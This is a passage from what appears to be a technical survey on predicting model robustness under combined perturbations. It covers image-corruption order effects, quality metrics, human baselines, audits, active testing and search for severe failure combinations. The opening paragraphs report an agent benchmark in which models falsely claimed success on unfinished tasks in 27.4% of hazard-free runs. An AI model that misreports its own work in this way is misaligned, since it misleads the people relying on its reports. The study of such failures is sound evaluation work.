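Lia and Dipta ran each task with no hazards, with each hazard alone, and with all applicable hazards together, which nearly always meant all four. The average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. They measured no pairs or triples, so the design tests how well results for single hazards predict the result for all four combined.

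Most of the loss may come from one hazard. On their own, requests from the wrong person made the models fail 42.2% of the tasks they would otherwise pass, which would bring the average to about 40%. The other three hazards would then only have to remove about a fifth of the remaining passes to bring it to 31.3%. A large drop under all four hazards therefore does not show that they interact strongly.

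Lia and Dipta look for interactions directly by recording seven types of failure, such as claiming success on an unfinished task. They count a failure as an interaction if its type appears with all the hazards present but in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Such cases resemble emergent failures, but chance can produce them too. The models falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs without any hazard. If they did so at random at that rate in every run, 28% of the false claims in combined runs would have no match in the four single-hazard runs. In practice, false claims probably cluster on difficult tasks, which would lower that figure, but separating chance from interaction requires repeated runs of the same task.

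Robot benchmarks have also begun to test higher-order combinations. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 policies under three chosen combinations, which drew their perturbations from one, two or three categories. The average robustness score, on the benchmark's own scale, fell from 16.5 with one category to 2.9 with three. The combinations can also differ in how harsh their individual perturbations are, so this drop does not measure the effect of each added category. With scores this low, a floor effect would also hide most differences between prediction rules.

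*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) includes a condition that applies all the benchmark's perturbations together. This is useful as a worst-case test, but a low score can result from many small losses. Ten independent perturbations that each remove only 5% of successes would leave about 60% of them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) stacks changes to an agent's instructions in a fixed sequence. Its light level replaces words with synonyms, its medium level adds reordering and distracting text, and its heavy level adds paraphrases and corrections. Each level's intensity is the sum of the weights assigned to its changes. This sum labels the inputs, but it gives no reason to expect the losses in accuracy to add up too.

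Training results from Xiao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that robustness to single perturbations carries over only partly to combinations. They trained π0.5 further on examples chosen to address its weaknesses, and its score in new scenes under one combination of perturbations rose by 31.8 points. Training on single-perturbation data from LIBERO-Plus raised the score by only 10.9 points, despite using more successful demonstrations. The first method's examples may have resembled the test more closely, so training on combinations may not account for the whole 21-point difference.

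## Combined image corruptions, damaged inputs and the order of application

Image corruptions can interact before any model processes the image, because each one changes the input to the next. The resulting image can depend on their order, and some combinations destroy information that every model would need.

### How corruptions interact within an image

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Random noise varies from pixel to pixel, so this averaging cancels much of it. If the noise is independent between pixels and has standard deviation $\sigma$, a Gaussian blur with a width of $s$ pixels reduces it to about

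$$\frac{\sigma}{2s\sqrt{\pi}}$$

The strongest image setting in *Which Source Wins?* (2026), a study of how far models rely on images and on text, shows how much the order of corruptions can matter. It applies a blur of width 3, then noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, then a contrast reduction. If the noise came before the blur, the blur would reduce the noise's standard deviation to about 2.4, and the image would look blurred but hardly noisy. The study treats the whole sequence as one level on a single severity scale, so its results apply only to that order.

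Contrast loss and compression also interact. JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a sum of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 16, a pattern of strength 12 is stored as 16. Halving the contrast before compression reduces the pattern's strength to 6, which rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears. Halving the contrast after compression leaves the pattern with a strength of 8.

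Some losses come from the limited range of pixel values. *DISTRACT* (2026), which applies corruptions to video one at a time, gives this formula for adding noise to a pixel value $I$:

$$I' = \mathrm{round}\left(255\cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{I}{255}+\sigma\eta,\ 0,\ 1\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise on a scale from 0 to 1, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Clipping is irreversible. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 200 and 250 on a scale from 0 to 255. Brightening them by 60 makes both 255, and darkening them by 60 afterwards makes both 195, which erases the edge between them. Darkening them first gives 140 and 190, and brightening them then restores the original values.

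### One configuration, two results

Suppose a program tries to find a bright stripe in a row of seven pixels by choosing the brightest pixel. The stripe is at the third pixel. Blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, counting pixels beyond the ends as 60. Noise adds 60 to the sixth pixel.

| Corruptions | Pixel values | Brightest pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 60, 140, 60, 60, 60, 60 | third (correct) |
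| Blur | 60, 80, 100, 80, 60, 60, 60 | third (correct) |
| Noise | 60, 60, 140, 60, 60, 120, 60 | third (correct) |
| Noise, then blur | 60, 80, 100, 80, 75, 90, 75 | third (correct) |
| Blur, then noise | 60, 80, 100, 80, 60, 120, 60 | sixth (wrong) |

The program succeeds under each corruption alone and when noise is followed by blur, but it fails when blur is followed by noise, which is an emergent failure. The configuration "blur at level 1, noise at level 1" therefore describes two tests with different results, and its robustness score depends on the order the tester chooses.

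Predictions from pairs also require each pair to be tested in the same order as in the full sequence. To predict the score for blur, then noise, then compression, a tester needs results for blur then noise, blur then compression, and noise then compression. A test of noise then blur would measure an interaction that does not occur in that sequence.

One way to choose an order is to follow the physical process that produces the image. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Image Restoration*, argue that most damage occurs in three stages: in the scene (rain or low light), in the camera (blur or noise) and in storage (compression). They tried more than 13,000 sequences of repair tools on 420 real photographs in five sets. The best sequence undid the damage in the reverse of this order for 87% to 98% of the images, depending on the set. This supports the three stages only indirectly,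 since the test was of repairs. Also, when an image has only one or two kinds of damage, many sequences would match the reverse order by chance. Repair order matters because, for example, brightening a dark image before removing its noise can amplify the noise (Choi and Oh, 2026, *DiTTo*).

If perturbations are always applied in their physical order, the 216 configurations of three perturbations need 216 tests instead of 916. Drenkow and colleagues take the order of corruptions from a diagram of which camera and scene factors affect which others. They also use 3D rendering software to simulate a camera with chosen settings. The software computes the combined effect, so they don't have to choose an order.

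A physical order doesn't suit images that people have compressed, resized and reposted many times. *GlobalForge* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, imitates this with chains of up to five operations drawn from a set of seven, with repeats allowed. There are 16,807 possible chains of five, ignoring differences in strength. A list with one severity level per perturbation can't describe an image that has been compressed twice at different strengths. *Q-Agent* (2025) makes ten damaged versions of each source image, varying the type, severity and order of the damage.

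### An experiment with up to six corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, measured accuracy on images with up to six corruptions. The corruptions were reduced contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise (which replaces random pixels), inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl, each at one fixed strength. They trained networks on clean images and on images with a single corruption, then tested them on 160 unseen ordered combinations. These were all 30 ordered pairs, 40 triples, and 30 combinations each of four, five and six. The images were handwritten characters, small photographs and faces.

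They compared three ways of training:

- Ordinary training teaches one network to classify all the clean and singly corrupted images.
- Contrastive training also rewards the network for representing an image in the same way whichever corruption it has.
- The modular method adds a separate part to the network for each corruption, trained to undo that corruption's effect on the network's internal representation.

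With one corruption, all three methods came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell as corruptions were added. Ordinary and contrastive training were far above chance with two corruptions and did fairly well with three, but were rarely above chance with five or six. Contrastive training was only slightly better than ordinary training. The modular method had the highest average accuracy in every case except pairs of corruptions on faces. However, it requires specifying which corruptions are present, and its results varied considerably between training runs. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and chose the run with the "most pedagogical results" for their main figures.

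In this experiment, single-corruption scores predicted accuracy under five or six corruptions very poorly. When all the single-corruption scores are close to clean accuracy, all the rules for combining them predict accuracy well above chance. The networks had trained on exactly those single corruptions, which raised their single-corruption scores much more than their scores on large combinations. Testers should therefore be especially cautious about single-corruption tests when the model's training data included the same corruptions.

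Mason and colleagues measured how similarly each neuron in the network's penultimate layer responded to different single corruptions. On handwritten characters, this similarity was no better a predictor and had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combined corruptions.

They did not test whether accuracy on pairs predicts accuracy on triples, but their data would allow it, because they report accuracy for each of the 160 combinations, including every ordered pair contained in the 40 triples.

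### Later experiments with pairs and triples

A small experiment in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) does include triples along with all their pairs. It tested GPT-5.1 on 482 questions about images that contain text, using five corruptions at medium severity. Clean accuracy was 61.6%. The published ratios between combined and single losses are enough to recover the single scores, if we treat glass blur and elastic distortion as harmless when applied alone. The earlier rules then give these predictions:

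| Combination | Relative product of singles | Log-scale formula from pairs | Lowest pair score | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift, glass blur, snow | 53.4% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| Colour shift, elastic distortion, snow | 53.4% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| Elastic distortion, glass blur, pixelation | 58.9% | 57.3% | 58.3% | 57.7% |

Every prediction is within about two points of the observed score, which is too close to rank the rules because a score on 482 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Even GPT-5.1's clean accuracy is a point lower in another of the paper's tables. The test was also easy, since the combinations lowered accuracy by at most eight points.

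The hardest pair was pixelation with snow. Pixelation alone lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and snow alone by 3.9, but together they lowered it by 12.7. None of the three triples includes this pair, so the experiment doesn't show whether pair-based prediction works when the interaction is strong.

*CLEAR* (2026) repeats the basic design of Mason and colleagues with a model that answers questions about images. The model was trained on images with one corruption each and learned to generate an image before answering. It was then tested on images with three corruptions each, drawn from 16 types and applied in sequence at medium intensity. Its accuracy averaged 65.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for the Bagel model without this training, but was lower than Bagel's on one of them. Some of what models learn from single corruptions seems to carry over to combinations, but the gain is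 small.

### Whether the answer is still in the image

If a combination of corruptions makes a traffic sign unreadable, a wrong answer is not evidence about the classifier's robustness.

Mason and colleagues' results include some failures that are clearly the network's. Inverting the colours and rotating the image lose no information, because both can be reversed exactly. Yet ordinary and contrastive training did not reach the clean-image accuracy on any pair of corruptions, even the reversible ones. (Handwritten characters are a partial exception, since an N rotated by 90 degrees looks like a Z.)

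Another result suggests that even the most heavily corrupted images kept some useful information, so missing information does not fully explain the ordinary networks' near-chance accuracy on them. Mason and colleagues trained a separate network to remove each corruption, then ran each image through these networks in sequence before classifying it. This method did poorly on images with two or three corruptions but often beat all the others on images with more. However, it had an advantage because the researchers specified which corruptions to remove.

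Testing a model without the image helps to estimate how low its accuracy can fall when the image is corrupted. Saxena and colleagues run this test on every model as a baseline. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without the image, often because the question already contained the necessary numbers. If a model scores no higher with a corrupted image than with none, the image isn't helping it, but we can't tell from the score whether the information is gone or the model fails to use it.

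### Measuring the quality of combined inputs

Arif and colleagues tried to separate implausible inputs from plausible ones by measuring input quality for all 1,296 configurations of four perturbations. For images they used *Kernel Inception Distance*, or KID, which compares a set of perturbed images with a set of clean ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of $d$ numbers. If $x$ and $x'$ are the lists for two clean images and $y$ and $y'$ are those for two perturbed images, then

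$$\mathrm{KID}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad k(u,v)=\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{d}+1\right)^3$$

The function $k$ measures similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pairs of images. KID is near zero when perturbed images resemble clean ones as much as the images within each group resemble one another, and a higher KID means lower quality.

For text they used *BERTScore*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. BERTScore uses these lists to match each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other, does the same in reverse, and combines the average similarities from the two directions. A higher score means the sentences are more alike. This is an imperfect test of whether the correct answer has stayed the same, because changing one word can reverse a question's meaning while leaving most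 of the matches intact.

Arif and colleagues then trained a random forest on the quality scores for single perturbations and pairs, and used it to predict the rest. The mean absolute error was about 0.1 on two of the five benchmarks and near zero on the other three. They conclude that input quality, like accuracy, can be predicted from tests of one or two perturbations at a time.

An error of 0.1 may be too large for the intended use. For one of their image benchmarks, they judge by inspection that images with a KID up to roughly 0.06 are generally valid. If KID has a similar range on a benchmark with a mean error of 0.1, the predictions can't reliably separate valid from invalid configurations. As with accuracy, a forest can't predict a quality worse than the worst in its training data, so if quality keeps falling as perturbations accumulate, some ruined inputs will pass the filter.

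Their example images show that the number and total severity of perturbations are poor predictors of image quality. Two versions of one image each had a total severity of 10. The version with four perturbations had a KID of 0.043 and looked valid, while the one with three had a KID of 0.088 and probably did not. Small amounts of several corruptions can damage an image less than large amounts of a few.

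A more basic problem is that KID does not reliably indicate how recognisable an image is. Arif and colleagues show that some images are recognisable while others with the same score are not, and that some images with worse scores are easier to recognise than images with better ones. This is expected, because KID is computed over a whole set of images, so every image in a configuration gets the same score even if the corruption hid the sign in some and missed it in others. KID also measures resemblance to clean images, not whether the answer is visible. Readable signs in strange colours could score worse than natural-looking ones with their numbers blurred away.

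### People as a reference

Asking people to identify the same corrupted images is a more direct check. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people classified images more accurately than neural networks under blur and noise. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people and networks trained only on clean images were almost equally accurate on clean images, but people were much more accurate on distorted ones. Further training on distorted images brought the networks close to human accuracy except at the strongest distortions, so many of their original errors were avoidable. Current models may compare differently, and *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) uses human performance as the standard for newer robustness tests.

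These results can't be multiplied to estimate human accuracy on combined corruptions, since that would raise the same prediction problem. People would have to be tested on the combined images. This would be useful for experiments such as *Dirty Pixels* (2017), which simulated the lens blur and sensor noise of a phone camera in light levels from moonlight to ordinary indoor lighting. With the dimmest light and the blur found at the edge of the lens, the Inception-v4 classifier did almost 60% worse than on the original images. Human accuracy on those images would help show how much of that loss was avoidable.

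People and a model have to be compared image by image, because they can have similar success rates without succeeding on the same images. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* found only a weak correlation between people's errors and networks' errors at high distortion levels.

A model can also exceed human accuracy, because a program can easily detect a difference of one brightness level out of 255, which people can't see. An image is worth keeping in the test if either people or a specialised model can reliably identify what it shows from the image alone.

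### How damaged inputs affect the evidence on prediction

Ruined images can make a prediction method look better than it is, because scores near the floor are easy to predict. Suppose 60 of 125 third-order configurations are at the floor, and a method is off by 1 point on those and by 15 points on the other 65. Its average error is 8.3 points, little more than half its error where the model still works. Adding harsher severity levels would lower the average further without improving the method. Researchers should report errors separately for configurations in which most images are still recognisable.

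Damaged images can also make a method look worse when information disappears suddenly. Suppose the lettering on a sign has a contrast of 50, haze, glare and a dirty lens each halve that contrast, and the camera then compresses every image with a rounding step of 16. The contrast before compression is 25 under one of these perturbations, 12.5 under two and 6.25 under all three. Compression rounds these values to 32, 16 and 0, so the lettering survives any one or two of the perturbations but disappears under all three. Scores from tests of one or two perturbations might not reveal this, as with the stop sign that has three cues, but a tester could find the problem without running the model by measuring the contrast left in the combined images.

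Whether to count such cases depends on what the prediction is for. A developer deciding whether a car can drive safely in haze and glare has to include them, because an unreadable sign is dangerous even when no classifier could have read it. A researcher comparing the robustness of two classifiers should analyse these cases separately.

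## Choosing which higher-order combinations to test

Every prediction method described so far fails on some combinations, so a tester who relies on one should also test a limited number of higher-order combinations directly. The best ones to test depend on the purpose. Testing randomly chosen combinations shows how often the predictions are wrong, but it is a slow way to find the combination that lowers the model's accuracy most.

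### Random audits

Suppose a tester has predicted a model's scores on thousands of triples, meaning configurations of order three. The tester picks 60 at random and runs them, and every prediction turns out to be within 0.1 of the measured score. If a fraction $p$ of all the triples had larger errors, the chance of drawing none of them in 60 attempts would be $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

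$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

If none of 60 randomly chosen triples has a prediction error above 0.1, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all triples have errors that large. If the true share were above 4.9%, 60 tests without a large error would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 tests without a large error. If one of the 60 predictions misses by more than 0.1, the limit rises to 7.7%.

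Five percent can still be a lot of triples. Ten perturbations with five levels each form 15,000 of them, so about 730 could have large errors. The audit also does not show how large those errors are. The worst prediction could be off by 0.11 or by 0.9, and a sample of 60 triples has only a 0.4% chance of including it.

The audit also gives no information about fourth-order interactions, because its sample contains no combinations of four perturbations. A version of the stop-sign classifier with four cues instead of three would pass every test of three perturbations. Checking fourth-order predictions requires a separate sample of fourth-order tests.

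The calculation is valid only if the tester fixes the predictions before seeing the results. A tester who uses the 60 results to improve the predictor needs a new sample to check the improved version. Because of measurement error, a triple whose true error is 0.12 can also appear to be within 0.1 about one time in ten with 1,000 images per test.

### Estimating an average

The same 60 results can correct the predicted average over all triples. Let $f_i$ be the predicted score of triple $i$ and $r_i$ its measured score, with $N$ triples in total and a random sample $S$ of $n$ tested ones. The corrected average is

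$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(r_i-f_i)$$

If the predictions average 0.62 and the 60 tested triples score an average of 0.05 lower than predicted, the corrected average is 0.57. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.06 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.008, compared with 0.026 for a plain average of the 60 scores.

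Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robots, using simulated trials as the predictions and real trials as the tests. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. The confidence intervals remain valid even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator doesn't narrow them. *X4Val* (2026) uses learned surrogates for the same purpose when the simulated and real trials don't match one to one.

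Predictions help less if the tester draws a new random image and a new random triple for every run, which is often the most efficient way to estimate an image classifier's average accuracy. This is because most of the variation between runs comes from the images, and a predicted score doesn't predict which images will fail. In the example above, an estimate from 1,000 such runs would have a standard error of 1.6 points without the predictions and 1.4 with them.

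*Active testing* chooses the most informative tests instead of random ones, but a plain average of their results is biased. For example, a tester who concentrates on triples with low predicted scores will underestimate the model's average accuracy. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, correct this bias by drawing tests with known, unequal probabilities and weighting the results. Suppose the tester draws $M$ tests from a pool of $N$. Let $q_m$ be the probability of the item drawn at step $m$, and let $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ be the probability it would have had in a purely random draw. Its result then gets the weight

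$$v_m=1+\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

When all the remaining items are equally likely to be selected, the weight is 1. In a large pool, an item with twice the usual chance of selection has a weight of about one half.

Berrada and colleagues used this method to choose which questions to label when testing language models, but the weights work the same way for choosing which perturbations to combine. Selecting questions with a surrogate that takes little compute typically made the error of the estimated average 25% to 50% lower than selecting them at random. Using the surrogate's own estimate of the average usually did worse. The main failure came from wrong labels. The method favoured questions with a large predicted loss, and 75% of the 45 questions with the largest losses were mislabelled. Images with no readable answer could distort a robustness test in the same way.

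### Tests aimed at likely failures

A tester looking for bad predictions can start with the highest severities, where TestifAI's regional error reached 11 points. Scores near the floor are easy to predict, so the most useful severe tests are those that leave most images recognisable and have a predicted score well above the floor.

Triples that contain a strongly interacting pair are also worth testing, especially where two prediction rules disagree. For example, the two earlier predictions for OpenVLA-OFT with a changed background, a moved camera and image noise were 37% and 20%, so one test of that triple would show which rule is closer.

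Neither approach reliably detects when a model can rely on any of several sources of information, as in the example of the stop sign with three cues, because the low-order scores may show no interaction. The tester can instead list every source of the answer and the perturbations that remove each one, then test a combination that removes all the sources. For a robot with three cameras, that means obscuring all three views together. One test is enough to reveal the problem, but the tester has to know about the redundancy beforehand.

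A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can use them to help find inputs that are close to failure. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) tested models that take an image and a text, altering one or both. For each input, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave to the combined input. They then added the changes in margin from the two separate alterations. Some inputs failed under the combination even though the model handled each alteration alone correctly, and the sum predicted the wrong answer in all but 16.5% of these cases. Most of these emergent failures were therefore accumulated damage from the two alterations, as in the threshold example, rather than a new effect of the combination.

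Margins would not necessarily have predicted 83.5% of these failures in advance, because the calculation uses the wrong answer from the combined test, which the tester doesn't know beforehand unless there are only two possible answers. Duan and colleagues also report this share only for failures, so it doesn't show how often the sum would wrongly predict a failure. The result is still a reason to save the margins from single tests and to test the inputs with the lowest predicted combined margins first.

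In experiments with four perturbations, Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of third-order tests to the training data improved TestifAI's predictions. They recommend reserving a small share of testing for third-order combinations when higher-order effects seem likely. They enlarged the training set in steps of 10% of the space, so the smallest number of third-order tests they tried would have been about 88. They didn't compare ways of choosing these tests.

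### Surrogates that estimate their own uncertainty

Some surrogate models give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, which a tester can use to choose the next test. A *Gaussian process* does this by assuming that nearby configurations have similar scores. In one common version, a single noise-free test reduces the standard deviation at another configuration from $\sigma$ to

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-e^{-2r^2}},\qquad r^2=\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}$$

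Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the levels of perturbation $i$ in the two configurations, and $\ell_i$ controls how quickly the similarity decreases as those levels move apart. If $\ell_i$ is three levels for every perturbation, the test reduces the uncertainty by 55% at a configuration one level away, and hardly at all at a configuration five levels away.

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used surrogates of this kind to test a physical robot arm. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and ran all 2,331 configurations of three tasks, at about a minute each. They then replayed these results to see how well a tester could have estimated them from only 100 trials per task.

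Each active method began with 30 random trials. It then used its surrogate to select the rest, for example the configuration whose predicted result was most uncertain, or the one that would most reduce uncertainty over the whole space. The active methods typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The most successful method trained several neural networks on the same results and tested configurations for which the networks made confident but conflicting predictions.

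Liao and colleagues describe random testing as a strong baseline. They always paired it with a Gaussian process for making predictions, so part of the advantage of the other surrogates may come from better predictions rather than better-chosen tests. The combined effect of several changes was also roughly the sum of their separate effects, which makes prediction easier. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well active testing works when changes interact strongly.

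After tests of all singles and pairs from three perturbations, a Gaussian process's uncertainty would usually be highest at (5, 5, 5), the configuration farthest from any tested one. Testing it would immediately reveal the stop-sign failure. However, the uncertainty estimates could be far too small. If every low-order score is 1, a Gaussian process fitted to those scores will predict almost no variation and give almost no uncertainty anywhere. The TestifAI forest would be even less useful for choosing tests, because its trees are nearly identical and their predictions rarely differ.

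### Searching for severe failures

To find the worst case, a tester can use the same kind of surrogate with a different rule, such as testing the configuration with the lowest plausible score. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) uses a surrogate-guided search to find the data corruptions that most damage a machine-learning system. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) uses random and evolutionary search, without a surrogate, to find harmful combinations of image changes.

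A search that only minimizes accuracy tends to find configurations that ruin the inputs. TestNav, which Arif and colleagues developed after TestifAI, searches for configurations that lower accuracy a lot while keeping the inputs similar to the originals. One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both accuracy loss and similarity, and better on at least one. Suppose A lowers accuracy by 30 points with a similarity of 0.9, B lowers it by 25 with a similarity of 0.8, and C lowers it by 50 with a similarity of 0.6. A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates, which in this example are A and C.

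TestNav searches for this front with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II:

1. It tests 110 random configurations and records the accuracy loss and similarity for each.
2. It creates new configurations by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and changing some at random. For example, (1, 4, 0, 2) and (3, 4, 2, 0) might produce (1, 4, 2, 1).
3. It tests any new configurations that it hasn't tested before.
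4. It ranks the old and new configurations together. Those that no other dominates rank first. It sets them aside and repeats the comparison to find the next rank.
5. It keeps the best 110, breaking ties in favour of configurations whose results are unlike the others, and returns to step 2.

Arif and colleagues tested TestNav on four benchmarks: photographs (Tiny-ImageNet), question pairs, and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). They had run all 1,296 configurations of each, so they knew the true front for both measures of similarity.

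TestNav found the whole front after testing between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations, or roughly 460 to 1,160 tests. The saving is small at the upper end of that range, because a random order would on average find the last member after 92% to 97% of the tests. TestNav was up to 2.15 times as fast as the other methods that found the whole front, but it wasn't always the fastest at finding most of it. Averaged over the course of the search, it had found the largest share of the front in three of the eight comparisons. Simpler searches that combined the two measures into one number did best in the other five.

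A version that searched only for accuracy loss did much worse, but one that searched only for similarity came close to TestNav and did better in at least one comparison. This suggests that many members of the front are mild configurations, which are easy to find without running the model. The published settings may be favourable, since the researchers chose them by how well they recovered the known fronts on the same benchmarks. A tester with a new model doesn't know the true front, so they can't tell when the search has found all of it.

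The fronts contain configurations of every order from one to four. Adding up all eight gives these totals:

| Order | Entries on the fronts | Share of all configurations of that order |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 19% |
| Two | 62 | 5% |
| Three | 56 | 1.4% |
| Four | 22 | 0.4% |

Nearly half the entries are of order three or four, but a higher-order configuration picked at random would rarely be among them. The front also depends on the similarity measure. On the image benchmark, it had four third-order configurations when the researchers compared each image with its own original, and 14 when they compared the whole sets of images using KID.

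### Failures that smaller test suites miss

A tester may also want to know which inputs remain at risk after the model passes a limited set of tests. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied this using 1,500 questions about images. They applied five kinds of image corruption and five kinds of text change at four levels each, which gave 40 single tests and 400 combined tests per question. Each combined test paired one image change with one text change, so the results don't cover higher-order combinations.

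Wan and Wang ran every test on four models, including Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the clean test and all 40 single tests, and Qwen3-VL answered 658. The two models got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong in at least one combined test, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests overall. The failures were concentrated in this minority of questions, each of which was answered incorrectly in about seven of its 400 combinations on average. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so most were not random.

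Testing only the strongest version of each combination takes 25 tests. Among the questions that passed all of these and all the single tests, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL still failed another combination. On one such question, mild blur with a few misread characters changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer from "Black" to "Brown". This can happen because Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so a stronger text change might not alter a word that a milder one did.

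They also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found:

| Which combinations to test first | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Those that most often failed for other models | 80% | 80% |
| The strongest | 65% | 68% |
| Those in a covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Random | 43% | 44% |

Failures of earlier models were the best guide, even though Wan and Wang took them from different images. Collecting those failures took more than 300,000 model queries, so the method makes sense mainly for a developer who already has the results or expects to test many models. A developer could extend it to higher orders by testing all the triples on one model, then starting its successor's tests with the triples that lowered accuracy most, though nobody has yet shown that third-order failures carry over this well.

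### Certifying a limit

None of these methods can guarantee that accuracy never falls below a given level, such as 70%. A random audit only puts an upper bound on the share of bad predictions, and a search that finds no failure may have missed one. Arif and colleagues likewise state that TestifAI's regional averages are not guarantees, and contrast the averages with neural-network verifiers, which check every sufficiently small change to a given input.

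If adding a perturbation or raising its level never corrected a model's error, a few tests could guarantee a minimum accuracy on the test images. The score at the strongest configuration would be a lower bound for every milder one. With ten perturbations, testing all 120 triples at level 2 would cover all 1,161 configurations with at most three perturbations at level 2 or below. But Wan and Wang's results contradict this assumption, since some questions passed the strongest tests and failed milder ones. Testers can make the assumption more plausible by designing each level to include all the changes from the level below.

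Without that assumption, the tester has to run every configuration within the limit. This is practical if the region is small enough. Running 1,161 configurations on the 12,630 traffic-sign images would take about four hours at a thousand images a second. The results would be exact for those images under those perturbations, but accuracy on new images could still be lower.
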